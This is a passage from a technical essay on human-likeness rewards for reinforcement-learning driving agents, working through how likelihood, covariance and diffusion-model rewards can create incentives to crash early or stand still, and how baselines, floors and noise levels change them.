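The log-likelihood and entropy terms must have equal weights. PPO normally includes an entropy bonus, but Chang and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.0001, which is 500 times too small to balance an α of 0.05. PPO also adds this bonus to the loss, so the agent gets no credit for reaching states where several actions are reasonable. To penalise divergence over a whole drive, the return must include the entropy term as well as the log-likelihood. *Advantage Matching* (2026), which concerns language models, writes the objective in this form, with log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log p(aₜ | sₜ) as a penalty at every step.

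Escontrela and colleagues derived VIPER's reward from a KL divergence between whole sequences of frames, which splits into a likelihood term and an entropy term. VIPER uses an exploration bonus in place of the entropy term. In the experiments that varied this bonus, it rewarded agents for reaching states where several learned models of the environment disagreed. Without the bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed, and performance improved as its weight rose to match that of the likelihood. In traffic, a bonus of this kind would also reward agents for crashing in new ways.

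### Why crashing can pay

Because log-probabilities are never above zero, even perfectly typical driving costs the agent something at every step. (With a continuous density the sign can reverse.)

With α = 0.05, the log-likelihood reward over forty typical steps is −40 × 1.20 × 0.05 = −2.4. If reaching the goal adds 1, a normal drive that gets there at the end of the scene has a return of −1.4. If a collision ends the episode, an agent that crashes at once, using a token of probability 0.001, loses 0.35 for the token and 0.75 for the collision. Its return is −1.1, so crashing is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are −1.3 for driving and −1.1 for crashing. Without discounting, crashing has the higher return whenever α is above about 0.042, or above 0.018 if the agent has no chance of reaching the goal within the scene.

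If the agent's part in the scene ends when it arrives, the same arithmetic partly reinforces the hurry that the reward is supposed to correct. Thirty steps at probability 0.2 give about the same total reward as forty at 0.3, so the agent can drive noticeably less like a person without losing reward if it finishes two seconds sooner.

Adversarial imitation has the same *episode-length bias*. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced it to the convention of giving zero reward after an episode ends. Agents therefore have an incentive to end episodes early if every reward is negative, and they linger or go round in loops if every reward is positive.

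Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested a case closer to a car crash. In some of their small grid worlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, touched lava or opened the wrong door. Agents with always-negative rewards settled on poor policies in these grids. In simpler grids, where only reaching the goal ended the episode, agents learned the task even when the reward was the same negative number at every step and so contained no information about the expert. Success in the simpler grids is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

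*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checks that would expose the problem before training. One is to take two drives, where people would agree on which is better, and check whether the reward ranks them in the same order. Another is to find the risk at which the reward makes the agent indifferent between a safe option and a dangerous one. In the example above, the agent would accept a 34% chance of crashing at the end of a drive if the drive took six seconds instead of eight.

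Knox and colleagues also warn against rewarding behaviour that only correlates with good outcomes, a practice they found in at least 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. A likelihood reward is partly justified because being predictable to other road users is itself a desired outcome, but this doesn't justify crashing early or refusing to move.

### What the repairs change

The table gives the return for an eight-second scene under several versions of the reward, with α = 0.05, no discounting, a goal reward of 1 and a collision penalty of 0.75. The figures are calculated, not measured from trained agents, and are based on the assumption that a typical token is also the most probable one.

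| Behaviour | No repair | Episode continues after a crash | Constant baseline | Baseline for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives typically and reaches the goal | −1.41 | −1.41 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Stays in a stationary queue | −0.04 | −0.04 | +2.37 | 0.00 |
| Crashes at once | −1.10 | −3.44 | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Letting the episode continue after a crash removes the reason to crash, because the agent still receives a negative reward at each later step. Cornelisse and colleagues' episodes end only when every agent has reached its destination, although they needed this protection less because their loss includes a KL term. Even when episodes continue, standing still remains the best option in the table. The human model also has to score what happens after a collision, and recorded driving seldom includes such situations.

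Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a reward for the state after the end of the episode, so that ending it no longer counts as zero. Jena and colleagues found that their version of this method didn't distinguish well between reaching the goal and ending the episode another way. They propose a reward that can be positive or negative, and prove that it removes the bias if the discriminator rewards every expert action and penalises every other action equally. That assumption is too strong early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from the expert, so such a reward tends to be negative at first and agents often learn to end the episode early.

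A *baseline* is a number that the program subtracts from each log-probability. With a constant baseline of −1.20, a typical step gets zero reward and the agent no longer gains by crashing. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2023) does something similar for robot arms, subtracting the mean reward of the expert videos and dividing by the standard deviation. But a constant baseline gives a positive reward to every step that is more predictable than average, so the agent in the table would get the most reward by sitting in a queue.

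A baseline that varies with the state avoids this. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, compare the probability of what a driver did with the probability of the most likely alternative:

log p(a | s) − max log p(a′ | s)

Researchers at Waymo developed the measure to detect surprising behaviour in traffic, but it could also serve as a reward. The most probable action earns zero in every state, whether the car is waiting in a queue or entering a roundabout, and the reward ranks the three behaviours in the table correctly. With a tokenised model, calculating it takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed all 200 probabilities. The reward is still mode-seeking, because the baseline is the same for every action in a given state.

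Training also subtracts the critic's estimate of the expected return, but this doesn't remove the bias. The estimate includes future likelihood penalties, so an action that ends the episode still does better than expected by avoiding them. Adding entropy to the reward helps, because the human-likeness term then averages zero for a policy that matches the human model, regardless of the scene's length.

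*Clipping* sets a floor on the log-probability, which limits the penalty for very unlikely actions. If the only way to avoid a crash is a swerve to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion, the swerve's log-probability is −20.7. At α = 0.05, its penalty is 1.04, which is larger than the penalty for the collision. A floor of −5 reduces the swerve's penalty to 0.25, so the agent has reason to swerve. Clipping leaves the length bias unchanged, because typical steps still incur a penalty of 0.06 each. It also removes guidance below the floor, where a slightly odd movement and an absurd one receive the same penalty.

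### Driving in uncertain situations

Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, in *RELACS*, argue that rewards based on video likelihood often fail in driving, especially in uncertain situations. Their alternative learns from simulated drives in which a car follows a wrong instruction or doesn't brake, and predicts penalties and progress directly. They scored YouTube clips of expert driving, near-crashes and crashes with both methods. VIPER, the video-likelihood method, averaged 0.35, 0.35 and 0.36 respectively, so it did not separate good driving from crashes. RELACS averaged 0.92, 0.82 and 0.54.

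These results show that VIPER's clip scores are a poor measure of driving quality, but Çakar and colleagues report no agent trained on either reward. Averaging over a clip can also hide a serious mistake. One token with probability 0.001 among 39 typical ones lowers the average log-probability only from −1.20 to −1.35. In training, however, the agent would receive the low reward at the step where it made the mistake. RELACS also had the advantage of learning from examples of bad driving.

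Some other video rewards depend even more directly on uncertainty. *Vista* (2024), a model that generates driving videos, produces several futures from the same frame and action and gives a higher reward the less they vary. *Diffusion Reward* also rewards low variety, because VIPER's likelihoods fell on expert videos that the model had not seen in training. On robot-arm tasks, its success rates were 35–38% higher than those of the strongest alternatives. A busy junction, though, has many plausible futures even when everyone drives well. *Vista*'s reward scored the expert, near-crash and crash clips at 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87.

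A motion model avoids part of this problem. A video model must predict every patch of the image, including shadows and passing scenery, and the agent's driving affects only some of them, whereas a tokenised motion model scores only the agent's next movement. Chang and colleagues' model also gives each vehicle its own distribution, so a neighbour's unexpected turn doesn't directly lower an agent's reward.

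The agent is still penalized for uncertainty about its own next move. On an empty straight road, the most probable token might have a probability of 0.9 and give a reward of −0.11. At the entrance to a roundabout, where people hesitate, creep forward or go, ten tokens might have a probability of 0.1 each, so the best available reward would be −2.30. That penalty is about twenty times as large for equally good driving. The objection therefore applies to motion models too, though the per-state baseline would largely fix the problem.

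Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a learned motion model on two real events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop. The plain negative log-probability stayed above zero during unsurprising driving, most visibly in the abrupt-stop event, while their corrected measure did not. Two events can only illustrate the effect, but its cause is mathematical and doesn't depend on the sample.

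They also point out that the plain measure depends on how finely one divides the possible positions. For a driving agent, the reward therefore depends on the size of the token vocabulary. Splitting every token into two equally likely halves lowers each log-probability by 0.69, which adds 1.4 to the penalty over a 40-step scene at α = 0.05, even though the driving is unchanged. A weight that is safe with 200 tokens could therefore make crashing worthwhile with 400.

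Chang and colleagues tested the plain log-likelihood reward in driving and found that it did not improve realism. Realism was 0.69 when they combined it with a goal reward and no KL penalty, compared with 0.70 for the task reward alone. They attribute the weak effect to the variety of human driving, which a reward for the single most probable action cannot reproduce.

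## How the covariance shapes the reward

When the human model is Gaussian, the likelihood reward depends on the predicted mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance determines how much reward the agent loses for a given departure from the mean.

### The formula and its gradient

For a motion x with d components (two if x is a position on the road), the log-density is

log p(x) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − ½ log |Σ| − (d/2) log 2π

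The quantity (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the *squared Mahalanobis distance*, which measures the deviation in standard deviations instead of metres. With one component it is ((x − μ)/σ)², so a car two standard deviations from the prediction has a squared distance of 4, and its reward falls by 2. The second term contains the determinant |Σ|, which measures the overall size of the spread. This term rises as the spread shrinks, because a density concentrated on less road must be higher there. The last term is a constant.

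The score is the gradient with respect to x:

∇ₓ log p(x) = −Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The determinant and the constant don't depend on x, so they drop out. The score is zero at the mean and grows in proportion to the deviation, like the force of a spring with stiffness Σ⁻¹.

### Spread and weight are one setting

Suppose the model uses the same standard deviation σ in every direction and every scene, so that Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. With human-likeness weight α, the reward is

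α log p(x) = −(α/2σ²) ‖x − μ‖² − αd log σ − (αd/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every motion. If all episodes have the same length, these terms add the same amount to every return and can't change which policy is best. That leaves the first term, which depends on α and σ only through the ratio α/σ². Doubling σ and quadrupling α therefore gives the same learning problem. A reward built from the score also depends on α and σ only through this ratio, since α∇ log p(x) = −(α/σ²)(x − μ).

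Multiplying a fixed covariance matrix and α by the same number leaves the reward unchanged, so only the shape of the covariance is a separate choice from α. For example, an engineer who tries five values of σ, each double the last, with five values of α, each four times the last, runs 25 experiments but tests only nine different rewards.

The identity fails when episodes vary in length, because the two constant terms then add a bonus or penalty for every extra step. It also fails if a program clips the log-density at a floor, because σ then determines how far the car can stray before the log-density reaches that floor.

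### Errors along the road and across it

Drivers on the same road differ much more in how far they have travelled than in their position across the lane. Suppose σ is 2 metres along the road and 0.3 metres across it. An error of 1 metre along the road lowers the reward by 1/(2 × 2²) = 0.125, while the same error across it lowers the reward by 1/(2 × 0.3²) = 5.56, or 44 times as much. If the car is 1 metre too far ahead and 1 metre too far left, the score is −0.25 along the road and −11.1 across it. The score therefore pushes the car almost straight back into its lane and does little to correct how far ahead it is.

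A single σ for both directions can't penalise sideways drift heavily while tolerating small differences in position along the lane. If σ is 2 metres, drifting a metre towards the next lane brings a penalty of only 0.125. If σ is 0.3 metres, the penalty is 22 at every step where the car is 2 metres ahead or behind, even if it fell behind by braking in an emergency.

The matrix also has to rotate with the direction of the road. Some models predict a separate variance for each map axis and assume that the two errors are uncorrelated. On a road that runs diagonally across the map, the best such fit to the spread above has a variance of (4 + 0.09)/2 = 2.05 on both axes. The penalty for the sideways error is then 0.24 instead of 5.56. A model can avoid this by also predicting the correlation, or by using axes that run along and across the lane.

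Learned spreads do take this elongated form. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner that predicts a region for the car's position three seconds ahead. In the paper's example of a straight road, the region is a long, narrow ellipse pointing down the lane, because the uncertainty is in the car's speed rather than its direction.

### Errors that last

Some rewards compare the agent's drive with a whole trajectory that the model predicted at the start, with a mean and covariance for each of T positions. If the model treats the positions as independent, the log-density of the trajectory is the sum of T separate log-densities, so a constant offset lowers it T times as much as the same error at one position. For example, if a car stays 0.3 metres to the left of the predicted path for eight seconds, at ten steps a second, and the sideways σ is 0.3 metres, the log-density falls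 by 0.5 per step and 40 in total. The reward therefore treats a driver's single, slightly unusual choice to keep left in the lane as 80 separate choices.

A covariance that also links different times fixes this. Suppose that the sideways variance of 0.09 consists of 0.08 from habits that last the whole scene and 0.01 from wobble that is new at each step. The matrix then has 0.09 on its diagonal and 0.08 everywhere else, and a constant offset δ has the squared Mahalanobis distance

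Tδ² / (0.01 + 0.08T)

which levels off at δ²/0.08 however long the scene lasts. The car on the left now loses 0.56 in total. A car that jumped from 0.3 metres left to 0.3 metres right at every step would lose 360. The independent model charges both cars 40, so it can't tell a steady habit from violent weaving.

A simpler way to avoid the repeated penalty is to have the human model make a new prediction at every step from the car's actual position. Once the car has moved over, the offset is not penalized again unless the model predicts that the car will drift back. Predicting the increments between successive points has a similar effect, because an error in one increment shifts every later position. Yang and colleagues' planner predicts increments, so they evaluate each one by the rewards of all the points that follow it.

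### Fixed or learned spread

A fixed covariance is the same in every scene. Suppose σ should be 0.2 metres in half the scenes and 2 metres in the rest. The best single value is about 1.4 metres. In the tight scenes, the penalty for a deviation of 0.6 metres, or three times the correct σ, is then 0.09 when it should be 4.5. In the loose scenes, the penalty for an ordinary deviation of 2 metres is 0.99, about twice what it should be.

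A network can instead predict the spread from the scene. *InsertAnything* (2026), which concerns robots that fit parts together, gives the relevant gradient for a Gaussian policy. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to log σ is

(x − μ)²/σ² − 1

Training a human model on the same formula raises σ where the model's errors are larger than σ and lowers σ where they are smaller. σ settles where σ² equals the average squared error for scenes of that kind.

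This average error is large where people differ, and also where the model predicts badly for lack of data or capacity. In both cases the reward pulls the agent less strongly towards the mean, which is reasonable if the predicted spread is accurate. However, Rudner and colleagues found with robots that the learned variance can shrink towards zero far from the demonstrations, where it should be largest.

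A learned covariance can also help an agent without being part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (2025) learns the policy's mean by reinforcement learning, fits only a scene-dependent covariance to demonstrations, and uses that covariance as exploration noise. The agent therefore tries more varied actions where its own actions differ from the demonstrated ones. Since the reward doesn't change, the agent can abandon those actions if they lead to low reward.

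### When standing still pays

When the spread varies between situations, the determinant can reward the agent for not driving. A stopped car will almost certainly be in the same place a moment later, so the model predicts its position with a small σ. Suppose σ in one component of position is 0.1 metres for a stationary car and 1 metre for a moving one. If both cars do exactly what the model predicts, the stationary car earns log(1/0.1) = 2.30 more per step before scaling by α. With α = 0.01, standing still for eighty steps earns 0.01 × 80 × 2.30 = 1.84 more than driving for eighty steps.

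For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. The gain from standing still exceeds the goal reward. In that simulator an agent stays in the scene after a collision, so it could hit something once, remain where it stopped and still have a net gain of 0.09. If both components of position have these spreads, the gain from standing still doubles.

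The agent has to stop first, and the model may assign this a low probability, but ten steps of braking at three standard deviations from the prediction incur a penalty of only 0.45, and the remaining 70 steps still add 1.61. Discounting makes the problem worse because the bonus starts immediately and the goal reward comes later. With γ = 0.99, the bonus over 80 steps is worth about 1.27, and reaching the goal at the end is worth about 0.45.

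Tokenised models also favour waiting, but their log-probabilities never exceed zero, whereas a log-density grows without bound as σ approaches zero. The sign of a log-density also depends on the unit of length. Changing from metres to centimetres lowers every log-density by 4.6 per component, which can make a positive reward negative and so encourage the agent to end the episode early instead of prolonging it.

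Agents can also end up motionless for other reasons. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a driving agent whose only reward was −1 for a collision. It settled at close to zero speed because nothing rewarded it for moving.

The table compares four versions of the reward in the example above. The agent does exactly what the model predicts, there is no discounting, and the goal is worth 1.

| Reward | Stands still | Drives to the goal |
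|---|---|---|
| Full log-density | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Floor of 0.5 metres under σ | −0.18 | 0.26 |
| Determinant and constant dropped | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average human log-density subtracted | 0.40 | 1.40 |

A *variance floor* limits the bonus and keeps the score from becoming extreme. The noise that diffusion models add to their training data has a similar effect, since it increases every variance. The floor also makes the score less precise. With a floor of 0.5 metres, the penalty for a sideways drift of 0.3 metres is 0.18 instead of 0.5. The floor reduces the incentive to stand still but doesn't remove it, so a larger α could bring the problem back.

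Dropping the determinant and the constant from the Gaussian log-density leaves minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. This is the same as subtracting the log-density of the most probable motion, the per-state baseline described in the previous section. Engineers can drop the determinant only once the human model is frozen. During training, the determinant keeps σ from growing forever, since a larger σ always shrinks the distance term.

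Without the determinant, though, the reward no longer penalises vague predictions. An error of 1 metre incurs a penalty of 50 where σ is 0.1 but only 0.5 where σ is 1, so an agent that drives imprecisely can gain by seeking out situations where the model is unsure. This seems the lesser problem, because an agent that follows the mean closely has no such incentive.

Subtracting the average log-density of human driving in the same situation changes the reward to ½(d − squared Mahalanobis distance). If the model's spread is accurate, human driving then receives zero reward on average in every scene. Driving exactly at the mean receives d/2 per step, which removes the preference for standing still but gives an agent that leaves the scene on reaching its goal a reason to arrive late.

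### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose half of drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half 1.5 metres to the right, each group having a σ of 0.3 metres. The single Gaussian that best fits this data has its mean at the obstacle's centre and a variance of 0.3² + 1.5² = 2.34. Its log-density is −1.34 at the centre and −1.82 on either path that drivers take. Driving into the obstacle therefore earns 0.48 more reward per step than following either path.

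A Gaussian mixture avoids this. Its density is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the probability of option k and N is the Gaussian density. The log-density is now −0.41 on either path and −12.2 at the centre. The score is an average of the pulls towards the two means, weighted by how well each component explains the car's present position. At the exact centre the pulls cancel. Only 10 centimetres to one side, the nearer path has 97% of the weight.

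A peak's height depends on πₖ divided by the spread, so the most popular option doesn't always have the highest peak. If 70% of drivers pass on one side with a σ of 0.6 metres and 30% on the other with a σ of 0.2 metres, an agent at the peak of the less common side earns 0.25 more per step, because the people who choose that side drive more alike. Dropping the determinant from each component would remove this effect, but the result would no longer be the log of a probability density.

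In *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction*, Raftari, Ebrahimi Soorchaei and Fallah (2026) use a variance limit to decide how many components a traffic model needs. They fit separate mixtures to speed and heading, and split any component whose predicted spread is too large. They tried standard-deviation limits of 2.64 and 3.16 m/s for speed and 13 and 15 degrees for heading. More components didn't improve predictions. On one dataset, the most confident six-second prediction had an average error of 1.85 metres with fewer components and 2.15 metres with more. They didn't train an agent on the mixtures. A reward based on them would still need protection against very small variances, which an upper limit doesn't provide.

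A related problem is that a reward based on squared distance from one recorded path favours driving down the middle when the agent can't tell which side the recorded driver chose. Suppose the two possible paths are k metres either side of the centre. Picking a side is right half the time, so the average penalty is ½ × (2k)² = 2k², whereas driving down the middle always incurs a penalty of k². If the penalty equals the distance instead, both choices have an average penalty of k.

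*DriveMLP* uses a reward that falls exponentially with distance, partly to make agents commit to one side. The paper compares the middle only with a correct guess. When wrong guesses are included, picking a side still earns more on average, but by a smaller margin. For example, if both sides are equally likely and the middle is far enough from each to earn 37% of the maximum reward, picking a side earns 57% on average.

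### How driving studies set the spread

No known driving study varies the covariance in a likelihood or score reward while holding everything else fixed. Most studies report results for only one choice of covariance, although a few come close to isolating its effect.

In 2020, Emuna and colleagues tried to reproduce human variation by changing the target instead of adding a covariance. They recorded four people in a simulator, chose the steadiest driver, and fitted a distribution to that driver's speed and road position at each point on the track. One reward compared the agent with the mean of this distribution. Another compared it with one of 100 sampled human-like drives, chosen anew for each episode. The agent drove almost identically on every lap when rewarded for matching the mean, and it reproduced the driver's distribution better when rewarded for matching the samples. It drove too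 fast with both rewards.

The changing target probably doesn't explain the extra variation. The agent didn't know which sample it was being compared with, so the best it could do was aim for the middle. With a squared penalty, random targets would only add a constant to the expected penalty. The actual penalty used absolute differences, for which the best fixed choice is the median. The group also switched off the random part of the policy for the first test and used a more flexible policy made of three Gaussians for the second. That change alone could account for much of the variation.

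Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, measured the standard deviation of speed along and across the road in 336 near-collisions between cars and pedestrians, separately for each kind of road user. Their reward subtracts the average speed from both the agent's speed and the recorded speed, then divides each by the standard deviation. The averages cancel, leaving −(difference/σ)² in each direction, where the difference is between the two speeds. This is a negative squared Mahalanobis distance with a fixed diagonal covariance and no determinant term, so it doesn't reward the agent for standing still.

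Pu and colleagues varied the reward's weights but not its standard deviations. Because α and σ² affect the reward only through their ratio, three of their settings still test the overall spread. These settings give the collision and goal terms equal weights and differ only in the relative weight of the speed term. That weight is 4.5 times as large in the second setting as in the first, and 13.5 times as large in the third, which is equivalent to dividing both standard deviations by 2.1 and 3.7. The first setting, which has the loosest spread, did best, with a collision rate of 13.8%, a goal rate of 76.4% and an average trajectory error of 0.179 metres. The second did worst (18.4%, 71.2% and 0.214 metres), and the third, the tightest, came in between (15.3%, 72.8% and 0.196 metres). Performance didn't change steadily with the spread, and three settings are too few to explain why. They also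 don't test the balance between the two directions.

In *SimWAM*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set that balance by hand. They train a planner to imitate recorded driving, then improve it with reinforcement learning while penalising squared differences from the frozen original. The penalty weights are 0.2 along the road, 1 across it and 1 for heading. These weights amount to an inverse covariance in which the lengthwise σ is 2.2 times the sideways one, compared with 6.7 times in the earlier example. Their main experiments compare network designs and ways of adding noise, but not these weights.

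*DriveMLP* divides the position error by the distance the recorded driver covered in that step, so the tolerance increases with speed. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, an error of 1 metre leaves 80% of the position reward at 15 m/s and 51% at 5 m/s. Making the reward three times as sharp for position and four times as sharp for speed, and removing the relative weighting of the two, lowered the benchmark score only from 86.5 to 85.9, so the exact spread seems to matter little within that range.

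Replacing the exponential with an inverse distance, still scaled by speed, gave 82.7. A penalty equal to the raw distance in metres gave 47.6. *DriveMLP* attributes the drop largely to the missing normalisation, but the raw penalty also removes the exponential and is never positive. With this method's discount factor of 0.7 and one reward per decision, an agent that stays half a metre off the path has an expected penalty of about 1.7 if it continues, compared with a penalty of 1 for ending the episode early. Some of the drop may therefore come from agents that had an incentive to end the episode.

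Yang and colleagues learn the policy's variances during reinforcement learning, while the frozen planner supplies only a reference trajectory. The penalty is the negative log-density of that trajectory under the policy's Gaussian, including the determinant term. If the policy's mean differs from the reference mean by Δ in one component, the penalty is smallest when that component's standard deviation σ equals |Δ|. The penalty therefore pushes the policy toward a narrower spread as it gets closer to the reference, which reduces exploration. They add a separate entropy term to prevent premature convergence. Reinforcement learning as a whole cut the planner's collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, with almost no change in its distance from human trajectories, but no experiment isolates the effect of the learned variances.

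They did test a learned spread elsewhere in the planner. When the network predicted a target region with its own width instead of a single target point, the average trajectory error fell from 0.53 to 0.48 metres and the collision rate fell from 0.10% to 0.05%. The width was part of the loss for imitating human drivers, so the result supports learning the spread when fitting a model of human driving. It doesn't show whether the same spread makes a better reward.

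## Rewards from the score function and diffusion models

Unlike a Gaussian human model, a diffusion model has no explicit covariance matrix. It learns which direction to move a noisy sample of driving to make it look human again, at many noise levels. An engineer who builds a reward from the model has to choose which level to use. Much like the covariance in a Gaussian reward, this choice affects how strongly the reward penalizes a given departure from human driving.

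### Learning the score by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a recorded piece of motion x, such as a car's positions over the next few seconds, and adds random noise to every coordinate:

y = x + sε

Here ε comes from a standard normal distribution and s is the noise level. The network receives y, the noise level and usually the scene. Its output ε̂ is a guess at ε, and training reduces the squared error of that guess over all recordings and noise levels. (Many diffusion models also shrink x as the noise grows, which amounts to a change of units.)

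The best possible guess is the average of ε over all the human motions that could have led to y, and it gives the score directly:

∇ log pₛ(y) = −ε̂ / s

where pₛ is the density of human motion after the noise is added. A Gaussian example confirms this. If human positions vary around zero with standard deviation s₀, the noisy positions have variance s₀² + s² and their score is −y/(s₀² + s²). The best guess at the noise is sy/(s₀² + s²), which is −s times that score.

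The noise also helps with motion that is absent from the human recordings. A car 2 metres from every recorded path lies far outside the training data when s is 10 centimetres, but the network has trained on many similar inputs when s is 2 metres. This reduces the false confidence that Rudner and colleagues found in Gaussian models, although the network still trains only on motion in recorded scenes.

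### Why the exact likelihood is costly

The score gives the slope of the log-density at a point but not its value. To find the value, a program has to follow the plan step by step as the model turns it into pure noise, and add up how much the model stretches or squeezes space along the way. It then combines this total with the density of the noise, which has a simple formula. Each step needs one derivative for every coordinate. An eight-second plan with 80 positions has 160 coordinates, so scoring it over 20 steps takes 3,200 derivative calculations. A random estimate can replace the 160 derivatives at each step with one calculation, but it makes the reward noisy.

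Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that an ordinary diffusion network outputs an arrow for every motion, but nothing forces the arrows to be the gradient of a single function. A reward built by following them could rank plan A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper's network instead outputs one number, the energy, and the program computes the score from its gradient, which rules out such loops. The energy still can't be used to compare one situation with another, because adding a constant to the energy of every action in a situation leaves the score unchanged.

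That constant caused problems in training simulated robot arms. With the raw energy as the reward, agents tended to stay in common states and stopped improving early. Subtracting the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state brought success close to that of a detailed hand-written reward. This average is a per-state baseline, like the one that stops a likelihood reward from favouring a stationary queue.

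Two ways of using a diffusion model require less computation. One turns the denoising error, the gap between ε̂ and ε, into an ordinary reward. The other uses the score directly as a gradient in the policy's update, without a reward.

### Turning the denoising error into a reward

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, developed the first approach for simulated human bodies. SMP stands for score-matching motion priors. At each step of training:

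1. The program takes the last ten frames of the agent's motion.
2. It adds noise at three fixed levels, numbers 8, 15 and 22 on a scale of 50.
3. The frozen diffusion model predicts the noise at each level, and the program computes the squared errors.
4. It divides each error by the running average for that level, then takes the mean of the three results, e.
5. The agent receives the reward exp(−κe), where κ sets how sharply the reward falls.

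The model can separate typical motion from the noise fairly well, but it treats part of an unusual motion as noise, and its prediction is wrong by that amount. Subtracting the predicted noise gives a cleaned motion x̂ = y − sε̂, and the squared error in the noise prediction equals (x̂ − x)²/s². The agent therefore gets more reward when its motion is close to the model's cleaned version of it.

Earlier methods that used diffusion models as training objectives usually sampled the noise level at random. Mu and colleagues fix the levels because error size varies greatly between them, so a random choice would make the reward fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the motion. They found that low levels respond strongly to jitter. High levels give more reliable guidance when the motion is far from the data, but the noise hides the details.

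The method needs three passes through the diffusion model per step. Training one walking policy took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for adversarial imitation, though the diffusion model covered 100 walking styles and the discriminator only one.

### The noise level acts like a covariance

The Gaussian case shows what the noise level does. Suppose human drivers' sideways positions have a standard deviation s₀ around their usual line, and the agent is d metres away from that line. The network receives d + sε, and its best guess at the noise is s(d + sε)/(s₀² + s²). The guess is therefore wrong by

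ε̂ − ε = (sd − s₀²ε) / (s₀² + s²)

Squaring this and averaging over ε, which has mean 0 and variance 1, gives the expected error:

(s²d² + s₀⁴) / (s₀² + s²)²

The expected error depends on the deviation d through the term d²s²/(s₀² + s²)². For a given d, this term is largest at s = s₀, when the added noise is as wide as the human variation. The table lists the expected errors for s₀ = 0.5 metres.

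| Noise level s | Car on the usual line | Car 2 metres away | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.92 | 1.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| 2 m | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With 10 centimetres of noise, the network can hardly distinguish the noise from ordinary differences between drivers, so even a car exactly on the line has an error near 1. At this noise level, the error changes more from one random draw of noise to another than it does when the car deviates by 2 metres. With 2 metres of noise, the network predicts nearly all of it, and the car's deviation changes the error only modestly.

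The noise level s also affects how heavily sideways errors are penalised relative to lengthwise ones. When σ is 0.3 metres across the road and 2 metres along it, a log-density penalises a sideways error 44 times as heavily as a lengthwise error of the same size. With the same noise in both directions, the ratio for the denoising error is about 500 at s = 0.3 metres and 4 at s = 2 metres.

Dividing by the running average changes this result. If the agent drives about as people do, the average error is s₀²/(s₀² + s²). After the division, the factor on d² is s²/(s₀²(s₀² + s²)), which has no peak and rises towards 1/s₀² as the noise increases. At high noise, the normalised error is close to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the data were purely Gaussian, high noise levels would therefore be preferable.

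But traffic is not purely Gaussian. In the earlier obstacle example, half of drivers pass 1.5 metres to each side of the obstacle's centre, with a σ of 0.3 metres. At s = 0.3 metres, the expected error is 0.25 on either path and 6.5 at the obstacle's centre. At s = 2 metres, it is 0.35 on either path and 0.17 at the centre, so the agent would earn more by driving at the obstacle than by going round it. This happens because the cleaned motion is an average over every human motion that fits the noisy input, and at high noise both routes fit.

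### What the bound gains and loses

The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so one strange movement can lower the agent's total reward by at most one step's worth. An emergency swerve that no driver in the data made lowers the reward about as much as a moderately unusual one. Because the reward is never negative, an agent can't gain by crashing early to escape later penalties.

The agent can instead gain by dawdling, as agents with always-positive rewards tend to do. The reward also still favours standing still. Suppose again that the human spread is 0.1 metres for a stationary car and 1 metre for a moving one. With s = 0.5 metres, κ = 1 and no running average, a car that does exactly what the model expects earns about 1.00 per step when stationary and 0.53 when moving. Over 80 steps at a weight of 0.01, standing still earns 0.38 more than moving. The difference was 1.84 with the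 full log-density, so the bound reduces the advantage of standing still but doesn't remove it.

Far from the data, the bounded reward is nearly flat. With s and s₀ both 0.5 metres and κ = 1, the reward computed from the average error is 0.78 on the usual line, 0.29 at 1 metre, 0.014 at 2 metres and 0.0001 at 3 metres. An agent that moves from 3 metres to 2 reduces its error by 5 but gains only about 0.014 in reward, compared with the 0.49 it gains by moving from 1 metre to the usual line, which reduces its error by 1.

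Mu and colleagues' running average offsets much of this early in training. When the agent moves badly, the average error is large, and a motion with an average error earns exp(−κ) however large that error is. However, the reward for a given motion changes as the agent improves, even though the diffusion model stays frozen. Mu and colleagues also start episodes from motions that the diffusion model generates, so the agent often begins close to the data.

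### A single reference instead of an average

Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, published a variant in November 2026 that avoids averaging different motions together. It uses *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries a sample from pure noise to data. The program mixes the agent's last ten frames with noise,

(1 − τ)ε + τx

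and then follows the learned velocity for four steps to a clean motion. The reward again falls exponentially with the squared distance between that clean motion and the agent's own. Several small steps lead to one particular motion, where a single large step leads to the average. The program draws ε once per episode so that the reward doesn't flicker from step to step, and it freezes the running average after an initial phase so that the reward stops drifting.

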